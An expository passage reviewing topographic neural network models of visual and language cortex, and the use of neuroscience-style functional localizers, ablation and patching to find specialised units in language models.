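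Cortinovis, Truong and colleagues (2025), who hadn't built the model, gave it a fairer test in *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks*. They scanned people looking at pictures of faces, bodies, hands, tools and other objects, then ran the same pictures through five TDANNs. On the underside of the human brain, animate and inanimate categories activated separate areas, and the networks reproduced this. But on the left side of the brain, the areas for hands and tools overlapped, with 45 per cent of the smaller area inside the larger. Hands and tools look different, but people act with both. In the networks, hands and tools did not activate the same units.

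Margalit and colleagues built the TDANN as a model of the underside, so this limits the model's scope more than it refutes the model. But it does count against their suggestion that the same recipe might explain maps throughout sensory cortex. A network that learns only from still pictures has little chance to learn how people use a hammer. Training on video may help with other maps. *Self-organized MT Direction Maps Emerge from Spatiotemporal Contrastive Optimization* (2026) trains a similar network on natural videos to produce the maps of motion direction found in area MT. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) puts units for vision, hearing and language on a single sheet.

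The spatial loss that gives the TDANN its maps also makes the network worse at object recognition. Margalit and colleagues froze the trained network and trained a linear decoder on its output to name the object in a picture, out of 1,000 categories. The decoder was right 43.9 per cent of the time, against 48.5 per cent without the spatial loss. The estimated wiring length between layers fell as the spatial loss grew stronger, so a brain may gain shorter connections in exchange for the lower accuracy.

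### A constraint on layout changes the geometry

Since an RDM ignores position, we might expect a constraint on position to leave representational geometry alone. It doesn't, because the network meets the constraint by changing its units' responses. One way to see this is through effective dimensionality, a measure of how many directions the activity patterns spread out in. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the patterns along the $i$th principal component, then

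$$ED=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

Two components with equal variance give an effective dimensionality of 2. If one has nine times the variance of the other, the effective dimensionality is $10^2/(81+1)$, or about 1.2, because the patterns lie almost on a line.

The link with the spatial loss is easiest to see when all $n$ units have a variance of 1. The variances along the components then add up to $n$, and their squares add up to the sum of all the squared correlations between units, counting each unit's correlation of 1 with itself. So

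$$ED=\frac{n^2}{\sum_{i,j}r_{ij}^2}.$$

Three uncorrelated units have an effective dimensionality of 3. For A, B and C, the squared correlations add up to $3+2(0.64+0.09+0.01)=4.48$, so their effective dimensionality is $9/4.48$, or 2.0. The spatial loss can't be small unless some pairs are more correlated than others, and those correlations lower the dimensionality. Distance doesn't appear in the formula, so swapping the positions of B and C afterwards wouldn't change the result.

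Margalit and colleagues measured effective dimensionality from responses to about 10,000 natural photographs. In the VTC-like layer, it was 27.8 without the spatial loss and 13.2 with it, compared with an average of 16.7 in human VTC. The spatial loss therefore brought the TDANN closer to the human value, but took it below that value. In networks trained on category labels, the spatial loss lowered dimensionality from 76.8 to 42.7, still well above the human average.

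The human dimensionality estimate comes from voxels, while the network estimates come from single units, and neurons in VTC may well have a higher dimensionality than its voxels. The claim that the drop from 27.8 to 13.2 makes the network more brain-like therefore depends on the voxel measurements, although the drop itself does not.

Linear predictivity, the most common measure for comparing a network with a brain, did not detect the change. It measures how well a weighted sum of a network's units predicts a recorded neuron's responses to new pictures. For neurons in macaque IT, the TDANN scored about the same as networks without a spatial loss. Margalit and colleagues then used a stricter comparison, pairing each unit with a single voxel. They chose the pairs that correlated best on one set of pictures and tested them on 515 others. On this comparison, the TDANN did substantially better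 than the alternatives, and the best weight for the spatial loss was again 0.25.

The rotated cat, dog and truck patterns show how linear predictivity and one-to-one matching can disagree. The original unit 1 responded at 4, 1 and 1, and after the rotation no unit did. Linear predictivity would still be perfect, because it allows weighted sums of units, and 0.6 times the first new axis minus 0.8 times the second gives exactly 4, 1 and 1. One-to-one matching has to use a single unit, and the best match is the first new axis, whose responses of 7.2, 5.4 and 2.2 correlate with unit 1's at only 0.78.

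A TDANN unit responds much like its neighbours, so it behaves a little like a voxel. That resemblance, rather than any likeness to single neurons, could explain some of the advantage in the one-to-one comparison.

RSA falls somewhere in between. Margalit and colleagues used Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation, to compare the similarities among the five localizer categories in networks with those in people. The TDANN scored 0.69 to 0.73, the network without the spatial loss 0.65 to 0.68, and people compared with one another 0.72 to 0.75. The difference between the two networks is real but small, and five categories give only ten similarities to compare.

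### Predicting what a current will do

A model needs the neurons' positions as well as their tuning to predict the effect of a current in IT. In *Topographic Deep ANN Models Predict the Perceptual Effects*, Schrimpf, McGrath and colleagues (2024) simulated four published studies that had stimulated or silenced parts of monkey IT, including studies of face categorization, face identity and small muscimol injections. They used measurements of neurons to set how far each treatment spread, and did not fit the model to the monkeys' behaviour. A topographic network reproduced the main qualitative result in all five tests, at least for pictures on the side of the visual field opposite the treated hemisphere. With a random layout, the network reproduced it in one of the five.

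This advantage is clearer than in the 2018 simulation by Rajalingham, Lee and DiCarlo, where a trained layout did only slightly better than a random one. However, passing here only requires getting the direction of an effect right, which is easy to do for any one study.

The layout matters because the current also affects units near the electrode. In these simulations, the extra activity shrinks with distance $d$ in proportion to $e^{-d/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is a length that grows with the current. Suppose one face-selective unit lies at the electrode's tip and four other units lie at a distance $\lambda$, where the effect is 37 per cent as strong. If all four also prefer faces, the total push towards "face" is $1+4\times0.37$, or about 2.5 times that of the first unit alone. If two prefer faces and two push equally hard the other way, the four cancel out and the total is 1.

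In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) used TDANNs to choose where to stimulate before running the experiment. The subjects were two macaques with electrode grids implanted in IT.

1. Record the electrodes' responses while the monkey looks at 4,000 computer-generated pictures.
2. Lay a simulated grid on the network's sheet, try different positions and angles, and keep the one whose responses best match the monkey's, electrode by electrode.
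3. For each electrode, generate sequences of seven pictures that gradually raise or lower the response at that site.
4. Simulate a current at the matching place on the sheet and predict how it will shift choices between the two end pictures.
5. Give the monkey the most promising combinations of electrode and sequence, with current on a random half of the trials.

On each trial the monkey saw one picture from the sequence, then looked towards the end picture that seemed more similar to it. The network's choice was the end picture whose activity pattern was closer to that of the sequence picture. The predictions therefore relied on the network's representational geometry as well as its map.

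In the first experiment, the predicted and observed shifts correlated at 0.53 across the two animals. The model predicted to some extent which combinations would work better than others, but it overestimated how well they would work. The monkeys' shifts were not significantly different from zero overall. The correlation is also uncertain because there were so few sites, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of 0.20 to 0.89 for one animal and 0.16 to 0.85 for the other.

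The second experiment tested only nine sites in one monkey, and the electrodes' signals were deteriorating. This time the current did shift the monkey's choices in the intended direction (p = 0.043), but the model no longer predicted which sites would shift them most. The correlation between predicted and observed shifts was 0.09, according to a 2025 preprint by Mehrer and colleagues. The first experiment had found a correlation but no reliable shift, so neither experiment found both. Mehrer and colleagues blame the fading signals, which is plausible, but they can't repeat the test because the implants have since been removed.

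They also had no comparison with randomly chosen sites and pictures, so it isn't clear how much the model helped. A network trained without the spatial loss predicted the first monkey's recordings about as well as the TDANN did, but it had no sheet on which to place the electrodes and spread the current. A map adds a way to predict which other neurons an intervention will reach and what those neurons respond to.

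Interpretability researchers seldom need that prediction. When they set a unit in an ordinary network to zero, no other unit in its layer changes, and the weights determine what happens next. Unintended effects still occur because a unit has several uses or because of its connections to later layers, but they don't depend on which units are nearby.

### Why everyone's face area is in the same place

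The spatial loss rewards similar units for being close together but does little to determine where on the sheet a cluster forms. In Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut's 2022 network, changing the random starting weights rearranged the category areas but left the rest of the representation much the same. The layout is more consistent across human brains. In VTC, face areas lie towards the outer side of the brain and scene areas towards the middle.

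*Retinotopic scaffolding of high-level vision* (Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut, 2025) tested whether connections from earlier visual areas could explain this. People usually look straight at a face, so it falls on the centre of the retina, while a scene fills the whole visual field. If long connections are penalized, face units should form near the inputs from the centre of gaze and scene units near the inputs from the periphery. The researchers trained a network on 100 categories each of faces, objects and scenes, showing the scenes about twice as large on average. They penalized long connections both within the VTC-like layers and from an earlier, retinotopic layer.

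All eight networks trained this way had the same layout, with faces at the central end, scenes at the peripheral end and objects between them. Blauch and colleagues then trained eight more without the penalty on connections from the retinotopic layer. These still had clear clusters for faces, objects and scenes, but their locations varied between networks.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the removed penalty, because Blauch and colleagues also raised the penalty on local connections fivefold to compensate. They also trained networks with the original local penalty. The clusters kept some order even without the constraint, tending to form vertical strips. Blauch and colleagues attribute this to the model treating the sheet's top and bottom edges as joined, which shortens connections in that direction.

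They also deleted strips covering a quarter of the units in the first VTC-like layer of the networks that had the constraint. Deleting the central end mainly hurt face recognition, and deleting the peripheral end mainly hurt scene recognition. The location of damage therefore predicts the deficit, as it does in monkey IT. But the clusters' positions came from the inputs and the size of the training pictures. In the networks without the constraint, a researcher would have to locate each network's face cluster before deciding which units to delete.

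## Transformers trained with a spatial layout

An ordinary transformer has no map to read, because the order of its feed-forward units is arbitrary and its residual stream can be rotated freely. Several groups have built or trained transformers to have a spatial layout, mainly to get better models of the brain, though some also hoped to make networks easier to understand. *Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2025) describes the brain's spatial organization as one way in which it is easier to interpret than a modern neural network.

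### Three ways to impose a layout

One method is to reuse the TDANN's spatial loss. *TopoLM* (Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2024) trained a 12-layer language model, similar in design to GPT-2 small, to predict the next word in web text. Each attention or feed-forward block adds 784 numbers to the residual stream. Rathi and colleagues placed these numbers on a 28 by 28 grid and rewarded the model when nearby ones had more strongly correlated activations than distant ones. They also shuffled the positions differently for every block, because without the shuffle the model lowered the loss by passing the same spatial pattern through all its layers.

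This loss makes the coordinates of the residual stream matter in a way they do not in an ordinary transformer. Rotating the stream would mix the coordinates and change their correlations, which would generally raise the spatial loss.

Binhuraib and colleagues built the Topoformer by changing the attention mechanism instead of the loss. An attention head computes two lists of numbers for each word, a query and a key. A standard head calculates how much one word should draw on another by multiplying the first word's query by the second word's key, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the products. The Topoformer arranges the coordinates on a grid and multiplies each key coordinate by the sum of nearby query coordinates, a step called spatial querying.

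The position of a coordinate affects what a Topoformer computes. Suppose a query is (1, 0, 2) and a key is (3, 1, 0). Ordinary attention gives a score of 3 + 0 + 0 = 3, and swapping the last two coordinates of both lists leaves it at 3. Now suppose the coordinates lie in a row and each key coordinate multiplies the sum of the query coordinates in the same and adjacent positions. The score is 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 + 0 × 2 = 6, and after the same swap it is 3 × 3 + 0 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 11. In TopoLM, the grid exists only in the loss, so deleting it after training would not change what the model computes.

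The Topoformer's second constraint, spatial reweighting, applies to the layer that processes the output of attention. Each unit in that layer receives input only from nearby units on the grid. The Topoformer also uses a single attention head per layer, because several heads would break up the map.

A third method, TopoLoss, acts on the weights. Deb, Deb and Murty (2024), in *TopoNets*, arrange the units of a layer on a sheet, so that the weights from any one input to those units also form a sheet. They then reward the network when each sheet of weights resembles a blurred copy of itself:

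$$L=L_{\text{task}}-\frac{\tau}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(C_i,C_i').$$

Here $C_i$ is the sheet of weights from input $i$, $C_i'$ is the blurred copy, $N$ is the number of inputs and $\tau$ sets the strength of the constraint. Suppose three neighbouring units have weights of 2, 2 and 2 from one input, and blurring replaces each weight with the average of the three. The weights stay the same, so the cosine similarity is 1. Weights of 3, 0 and 0 would become 1, 1 and 1, and the similarity would be 0.58.

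Deb and colleagues applied TopoLoss to convolutional networks, a vision transformer and two small language models. In the language models, they constrained the first layer of each feed-forward block.

The layouts usually reduce performance, though not on every test. In the table, BLiMP tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair, and GLUE is a collection of language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

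| Network | Test | With layout | Without layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopoLM | BLiMP | 71 | 76 |
| TopoLM | GLUE | 68 | 65 |
| One-layer Topoformer | Sentiment of film reviews | 75 | 83 |
| 16-layer Topoformer | GLUE | 75.3 | 76.9 |

The last row understates how much the Topoformer design lowers performance, because the network without a layout also had a single attention head per layer. An otherwise similar network with several heads scored 78.1. For TopoNets, the drop depends on the strength of the constraint. Deb and colleagues report a 3 per cent drop in image classification for a network comparable to the TDANN, which had a 6 per cent drop, but their strongest setting led to a 25 per cent drop. One of their two language models did about as well on BLiMP with a layout as without, and the other came close.

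### What the maps showed

Rathi and colleagues tested TopoLM with words from earlier brain-imaging experiments. Some parts of the human left hemisphere respond more to verbs and others more to nouns. To measure how strongly these preferences cluster, they used Moran's $I$, which compares each point on a map with its neighbours. It is near 1 if neighbours have similar values, near 0 if the arrangement is random, and negative if neighbours tend to differ. For the contrast between verbs and nouns, Moran's $I$ was 0.48 in TopoLM, 0.11 in the same model without the spatial loss, and 0.96 in human fMRI data.

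Since a voxel averages over many neurons, Rathi and colleagues also blurred the models' activations to imitate a scanner. This raised TopoLM's score to 0.81 and the score of the model without a layout to 0.60. Much of the resemblance to the human figure therefore comes from averaging, which makes any map smoother.

A comparison of concrete and abstract words is more informative, because the spatial loss contains nothing about meaning. Moseley and Pulvermüller found that some areas of cortex respond differently to verbs and nouns when the words are concrete, but not when they are abstract. In TopoLM, verb-noun clustering was 0.80 for concrete words and 0.23 for abstract ones. Without the spatial loss, the values were 0.11 and 0.12. The match with people is only qualitative, because Rathi and colleagues did not have the scans from Moseley and Pulvermüller's study.

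TopoLM's language-selective units also differed from human language areas in that they did not respond more to sentences than to lists of unconnected words. The model without a layout showed the same difference, so the problem lies in what the units respond to rather than where they are.

A map can also be smooth while the units on it have no reliable preferences. When Rathi and colleagues ran their verbs and nouns through the 16-layer Topoformer, Moran's $I$ was 0.66, higher than TopoLM's score before blurring, but only about 11 per cent of the units had a statistically significant preference. With Moseley and Pulvermüller's concrete words the score was 0.60, and no unit had one. (This Topoformer had less training text than TopoLM, so its lack of preferences may not be the fault of its layout.)

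Binhuraib and colleagues had more success with whole sentences. They compared eight pairs of sentence types and found clear regions for animate versus inanimate subject matter, concrete versus abstract, and visual versus motor. Grammatical contrasts, such as whether the verb agreed with its subject, gave much weaker maps. But even the clear regions came from small differences between nearly identical activity patterns.

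Binhuraib and colleagues acknowledge that activations overlapped heavily across categories, as they do in transformers without a spatial layout. They also found it hard to interpret the dimensions along which the maps were organized, both in the model and in the human language areas they scanned. A map makes it easy to see that two kinds of sentence affect a network differently, but finding out what the difference is takes further work.

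A spatial layout can still help researchers find units worth studying. Deb and colleagues measured how quickly each unit in one of their language models loses the influence of earlier words. Some clusters of units fit a curve that falls off fast, others fit a curve with a long tail, and a third kind fit neither. The layout made the units in this third kind of cluster easy to notice but did not explain their behavior.

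### Patching a vision transformer

A layout would be more useful to interpretability researchers if it also made single units easier to label. Many units in ordinary networks are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A unit that responds to just one is monosemantic. The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by spreading each feature over many of them. It isn't obvious why a spatial constraint would prevent superposition, since two neighbouring units that both respond to cats and trucks satisfy the constraint as well as two that respond only to cats.

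Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, tested both single units and groups of units. They trained a vision transformer to sort photographs into 100 classes and arranged the outputs of each attention block on a 16 by 24 sheet. They penalized the squared differences between the weights of adjacent units. They call this penalty TopoLoss, but it does not use Deb and colleagues' blurred copy. They trained three networks at each of three penalty strengths (0, 0.1 and 1).

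Their measure of monosemanticity depends on how a unit's activation is spread over the classes:

$$M=\frac{H_{\max}-H}{H_{\max}}.$$

$H$ is the entropy of that spread, and $H_{\max}$ is its value when all classes activate the unit equally. With four classes, $H_{\max}$ is 2 bits. A unit that responds to only one class has an entropy of 0 and scores 1. A unit that responds equally to two classes has an entropy of 1 bit and scores 0.5, and a unit that responds equally to all four scores 0.

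For groups of units, they used activation patching, which involves recording some units' activations while the network runs on one input, then substituting them for the same units' activations while it runs on another. If the output changes a lot, those units carry information that later layers use. In the two-unit example, a later unit computed three times unit 1 minus unit 2, which gave 1 for the truck. Copying unit 1's activation of 4 from the cat into the truck's run raises the result to 10, a change of 9. Copying unit 2's activation of 6 instead lowers it to −3, a change of 4. By this test, unit 1 matters 2.25 times as much as unit 2 for this pair of pictures.

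Ranka and colleagues picked 20 classes at random and found the 16 units that each class activated most. They copied those units' activations from the network's run on a picture of that class into its run on a picture of another class, and measured how much the network's output score changed. They then divided this change by the change from copying 16 random units.

| | No penalty | Strength 0.1 | Strength 1 |
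|---|---|---|---|
| Patching ratio | 1.68 | 2.27 | 2.79 |
| Monosemanticity | 0.234 | 0.235 | 0.236 |
| Average distance between the 16 units | 10.60 | 10.53 | 9.95 |
| Accuracy | 61.2% | 61.4% | 59.6% |

At the highest strength of the spatial penalty, the selected units had 2.79 times the effect of random ones. The most active units already had 1.68 times the effect of random ones without any penalty (first column), so the penalty accounts for a 66 per cent rise in this ratio.

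Single units became no more selective. A unit that responded equally to 34 of the 100 classes and not at all to the rest would score 0.234, and a score of 0.236 corresponds to almost the same number of classes. Ranka and colleagues point out that patching tests what a set of units does together, which a score for one unit at a time cannot measure. They also note that their measure could miss a unit that represents one clear feature other than a class, such as a texture shared by many kinds of object.

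Ranka and colleagues call their sets of 16 units topographic clusters, but they chose the units by activation, not position. The penalty brought the units 6.1 per cent closer together, to an average distance of 9.95 on the sheet. The expected distance is 10.62 for 16 units picked at random and about 2.1 for a compact four-by-four block, so these units are scattered across most of the sheet. The experiment shows that the penalty concentrates influence in the most active units, but not that the influence is concentrated in one part of the sheet. Testing that would require comparing the effects of patching compact blocks and scattered sets of equally active units.

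The statistical evidence is also not very secure. Treating the 20 classes in each of three networks as 60 separate cases gives a p-value below 0.0001, but classes in the same network share all its weights, so they aren't independent. A test on the averages of the three networks gives p = 0.082. In a smaller, four-layer transformer, the ratio was 1.19 without the penalty, 1.42 at a penalty strength of 0.1 and 1.12 at a strength of 1. Ranka and colleagues trained that network once per setting, so they can't say whether its size was the reason for these results.

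They also fitted sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large learned set. At the highest strength, the average number of active features fell by 11 per cent, from 1,274 to 1,134. This might mean less superposition, but the constrained networks were also less accurate, and accuracy alone accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in the count. Counts above a thousand are also not very sparse, and they don't fit the paper's description of the autoencoder, which should have allowed only 32 active features. The features were no more selective for particular classes than before.

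### Weights or activations

A network can satisfy a spatial constraint in ways its designers did not intend, and the risk depends on what they constrain. *Beyond topography* (Truong and Hasson, 2026) compared two constraints in convolutional networks. One rewarded adjacent units for similar incoming weights, and the other for correlated activations. Neither constraint covered distant units. The largest network was a pretrained image classifier, trained further on 100 classes after a grid of 256 units was added near the end.

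Accuracy stayed at about 89 per cent under both constraints, and both made the map smoother. Only the weight constraint put strongly correlated units near one another while leaving distant units less alike. Under the activation constraint, nearly every unit became correlated with every other, because the network had added a strong signal, shared across the whole grid, that varied in size from picture to picture. This signal made neighbours correlate, as the constraint required, but carried little information about the picture's class.

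The shared signal greatly lowered effective dimensionality, which measures how many directions the activity patterns spread out in. It fell from 53 without a constraint to about 1 with the activation constraint. When Truong and Hasson rescaled each picture's activity pattern to the same length, which removes most of the shared signal, it returned to between 44 and 49. Under the weight constraint it fell to 38 or 21, depending on the constraint's strength, and rescaling made almost no difference. So a low effective dimensionality in a topographic network can mean either that its representation is more compact or only that one large signal hides the rest.

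TopoLM's loss discourages this shortcut by requiring correlations to fall with distance. But Truong and Hasson point out that losses of this kind train for clustering, so finding clusters afterwards is unsurprising. TopoLM's more interesting results are the ones its loss did not train for, such as the difference between concrete and abstract words.

The choice of constraint may also affect single units. In Truong and Hasson's two smaller networks, the activation constraint produced more units that were highly selective for one class than either the weight constraint or no constraint did. But in the network for handwritten digits, selective units separated their best class from their second-best less clearly than they did without a constraint. Ranka and colleagues tested only a penalty on weights, so their result may not hold for other kinds of constraint.

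### Structure revealed or created

If a spatial layout only rearranged existing units, a topographic network would be a convenient way to view an ordinary one. The best evidence on whether the layout does more than that comes from Topo-Omni, the model that puts vision, hearing and language on a single sheet. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* started from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, an existing model that takes in text, pictures and sound, and trained it further on 4,364 videos. The training targets were the original model's captions, chosen so that its abilities would change as little as possible.

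After each layer they inserted a matrix $W$ that converts the activations $h$ into positions on the sheet, followed by a second matrix, $W^{+}$, that converts them back. As long as $W$ loses no information,

$$W^{+}(Wh)=h,$$

and the next layer receives what it would have received anyway. $W$ starts out very close to leaving the activations alone, and training with a spatial loss then adjusts it. A unit on the finished sheet can therefore be a mixture of many of the original coordinates. The method can choose new axes as well as new positions.

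Topo-Omni developed clusters for faces, scenes, voices and other categories. A control version started from the same original model and had the same extra training without the spatial loss. It had about as many selective units, with preferences about as strong, but they were scattered over the sheet, as orientation-tuned neurons are in mice. In this case, the selectivity came from the original model, and the spatial loss grouped the selective units into clusters. Topo-Omni scored 43.8 per cent on a test that combines pictures, sound and text, and the control scored 43.7 per cent.

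That result may depend on starting from a finished model and training it to imitate itself. A constraint that acts while a network is learning, or that is strong enough, can change the network's geometry, as it did in the TDANN. Truong and Hasson compared the RDM of their grid layer with the RDM of the layer below it. The two correlated at 0.93 without a constraint, 0.70 with the activation constraint, and 0.88 and 0.76 with the weaker and stronger weight constraints. Distances measured in a topographic network are therefore unreliable evidence about distances in an ordinary one. Ranka and colleagues' patching ratios are also unreliable evidence about ordinary networks, because they rose with the strength of the penalty.

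Preferences for particular categories are more likely to carry over, and researchers can check them by running the same inputs through the ordinary network. The same check applies to discoveries that seem to come from a map. Topo-Omni's developers used the model to propose contrasts between kinds of video, then looked for matching areas in brain scans of 83 people who had watched the clips. They report two previously undescribed networks, mainly in the frontal part of the brain, one for animals and one for natural landscapes. But all the landscape segments came from one mountain biking film and all the animal segments from one nature documentary, so the areas might be responding to something else about those films. The layout also wasn't essential to the search. A separate model without one grouped the segments by content, and the developers say a version of Topo-Omni without a layout could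 also supply the selectivity.

Topo-Omni's clusters affect its behaviour. Its developers computed the average difference between activations for faces and for everything else, and added it to some of the face-selective units. Once they had done this to 15 per cent of those units, the model reported a face for nearly every input. Shifting activations in the opposite direction, in the most face-selective tenth of the units in the visual part of the model, reduced face identification almost to zero but left identification of bodies, scenes and objects largely unaffected. Suppressing units selective for bodies, scenes or objects had little effect on face identification. The developers chose all these units by their responses, and acknowledge that the same method works in models without a spatial layout.

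## Functional localizers applied to language models

Functional localizers don't require a map. Topo-Omni's face units can be identified without using its sheet, and neuroscientists define the human language network as the tissue that responds more to sentences than to strings of made-up words, wherever it lies in a particular person's brain.

*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) reviews what neuroscientists know about the brain's language network. The network lies mostly in frontal and temporal areas of the left hemisphere, and it responds more strongly to language than to music or arithmetic. People with damage confined to these areas lose much of their language but largely keep their arithmetic, general reasoning and grasp of what other people think. The effects of this damage show that language depends on the network and that several other abilities don't,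 whereas a scan alone would show only that the network responds more strongly to sentences.

### From voxels to units

AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same contrast on language models. They studied 18 models in all, ten of them in the language experiments.

1. Run the model on 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, each 12 words long and cut to at most 12 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads).
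2. At the last token, record every unit's activation at the output of every transformer block. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 32 blocks of 4,096 units give 131,072 units.
3. Score each unit by how reliably it prefers sentences.
4. Keep the units with the highest scores, up to 1 per cent of the total.
5. Ablate them, which removes their contribution to later layers, and test the model's language.
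6. Do the same with equally many units picked at random from the rest, three times over.

The score is a statistic called Welch's $t$:

$$t=\frac{M_s-M_n}{\sqrt{\sigma_s^2/n_s+\sigma_n^2/n_n}}.$$

Here $M_s$ and $M_n$ are the unit's average activations for sentences and non-words, the $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances, and $n_s$ and $n_n$ are the numbers of stimuli. With $n$ stimuli of each kind, $t$ equals the $d'$ from the face-cell experiments multiplied by $\sqrt{n/2}$. A unit with a $d'$ of 0.2 has a $t$ of 2.2 with 240 stimuli of each kind, but only 0.45 with 10.

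The intact models averaged 73 per cent on three sets of language tests. Removing 0.125 per cent of their units (between 46 and 256 units) lowered the average to 61 per cent when the units were language-selective, but left it at 73 per cent when they were chosen at random. Removing 1 per cent lowered it to 45 per cent for language-selective units and 71 per cent for random ones. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B still finished the sentence after losing random units, but repeated the word "fool" after losing language-selective ones. Losing language-selective units affected some models much more than others. At 0.125 per cent, Gemma-2B lost 24 points and Llama-3.1-8B lost less than 2.

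The selected units also behaved like the human network on new material. They responded most to sentences, less to scrambled words and to grammatical nonsense, and less to arithmetic and computer code than to natural language. (TopoLM's language units had failed the comparison between sentences and unconnected words.)

AlKhamissi and colleagues then used weighted sums of the units to predict brain scans of people reading. With very small sets, language units predicted the scans better than random units did. This advantage disappeared in both datasets once the sets reached 0.5 per cent of units, perhaps because several hundred random units already contain most of the same information. So at 1 per cent, the set size at which ablation did the most damage, language units predicted the scans no better than random units.

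### Reasoning and theory of mind

Neuroscientists have localizers for other brain networks. The multiple-demand network responds more as a task gets harder, and its localizer compares responses to hard and easy sums. The theory-of-mind network is active when people think about what others believe. Its localizer compares responses to ten stories in which someone holds a false belief with responses to ten in which a photograph, map or sign is out of date.

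AlKhamissi and colleagues applied localizers for reasoning and theory of mind to ten models and got inconsistent results. They found signs of specialization for reasoning in three models and for theory of mind in four. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice mathematics problems and on questions about false beliefs after they ablated 1 per cent of units.

| Model and test | Intact | Localized units ablated | Random units ablated |
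|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini, mathematics | 40% | 32% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 49% | 40% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B, false beliefs | 79% | 64% | 70% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini, false beliefs | 51% | 18% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, false beliefs | 82% | 77% | 47% |

The first and third rows are what we'd expect if the localizer had found the right units. In the last row, removing the units most selective for false-belief stories hurt performance much less than removing random ones. Phi's fall to 18 per cent isn't purely a loss of theory of mind, because its accuracy on true-belief questions rose from 86 to 98 per cent. It seems to have started favouring one kind of answer.

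### What a poor contrast selects

A localizer picks up every difference between its two sets of stimuli. The hard sums included 151 + 192 and the easy ones included 7 + 15, so a unit that responds to three-digit numbers would pass this test even if it contributed nothing to difficult reasoning.

The procedure also selects the top 1 per cent of units, 1,310 of 131,072, even when no unit has a real preference. With ten stories on each side, about 1 per cent of units with no preference would score above 2.6 by chance. A score of 2.6 corresponds to a $d'$ of about 1.1, which would have counted as face-selective in the monkey experiments.

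Researchers can guard against this by selecting units on some stimuli and measuring their preferences on others. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) did this in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* for single units that seemed selective for particular concepts. In a representative model, $d'$ fell from about 6 to about 2 on new stimuli, and for several concepts it fell below the level for made-up concepts.

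Held-out stimuli don't help if the selection rule excludes some of the relevant units. Wu and colleagues looked for units tuned to numbers in 17 models. When they ranked units by linear correlation with the number, they found only units whose activation steadily rose or fell as the number increased. When they fitted a curve instead, they found units in every model that the linear ranking had missed, which responded most to some number in the middle of the range.

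Theory-of-mind localizers may work better with more stimuli. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) built four localizers with 100 new items per condition, covering false beliefs, communication, economic games and moral judgement. They also selected units more strictly, requiring each to pass several comparisons instead of one on the pooled data. They report causal evidence for theory-of-mind units and attribute the weaker earlier result to its very small set of stories.

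### What ablation damage shows

Random units are a weak control. Units that pass a localizer may have larger activations than most, and zeroing a unit whose activation is usually 50 disturbs the next layer far more than zeroing one whose activation is usually 1, regardless of what the units represent. Language units also tend to cluster in certain layers, while random units are spread across all layers. A fairer control would match the two sets for layer and typical activation, or use units from a localizer for another ability.

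Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tried stricter controls on 11 language models and 5 models that also accept images. First, they ablated the units with the lowest activation on the task. On mathematics problems, this reduced performance significantly more than ablating the units the localizer had chosen. (Activations at the output of a block can be negative, so the lowest may be far from zero.) They also swapped localizers. On all three theory-of-mind tests, ablating the units from the arithmetic localizer reduced performance more than ablating the units from the theory-of-mind localizer.

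Even a large deficit with a good control shows only that the task depends on those units, which may also do other things. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge this about their language units, because a model without them can't process a question and so fails any task posed in words. In people, by contrast, damage to the language network spares arithmetic. Neuroscientists put most trust in a double dissociation, where damage to one region impairs one ability but not another, and damage to a second region does the reverse.

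The absence of a deficit is also hard to interpret. If two sets of units carry the same information, removing just one of them may cause no deficit.

### Four kinds of task in six models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tests six models, with between 24 and 123 billion parameters, for double dissociations among four abilities that rely on different networks in the human brain. It uses 46 tasks: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 on physical intuition and 9 on reasoning about people.

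They chose units by their effect on the answer instead of their preference for a kind of text. Each task consists of pairs of problems that differ slightly and have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Han and colleagues ran the model on both and gave each hidden feed-forward unit $i$ a score:

$$\text{score}_i=(z_i^{\text{original}}-z_i^{\text{alternative}})\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}.$$

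Here $z_i$ is the unit's activation, $L$ measures how strongly the model favours the original problem's answer over the alternative's, and the derivative is how fast $L$ changes with $z_i$. This method, called attribution patching, estimates the results of activation patching without having to patch each unit in turn.

In the two-unit example, let the cat be the original, the truck the alternative, and $L$ the later unit's result (3 × unit 1 − unit 2). Unit 1 scores (4 − 1) × 3 = 9, and unit 2 scores (6 − 2) × (−1) = −4. These scores exactly match the changes that patching produced. In a real network they would only approximate those changes, because nonlinear steps follow each unit.

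For each task, Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1 per cent of units, counting only positive scores. They compared two tasks' sets $A$ and $B$ with the Jaccard index, the number of shared units divided by the number in either set:

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

The index averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks of the same kind and 3.0 per cent for tasks of different kinds. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone largely reproduced the four kinds.

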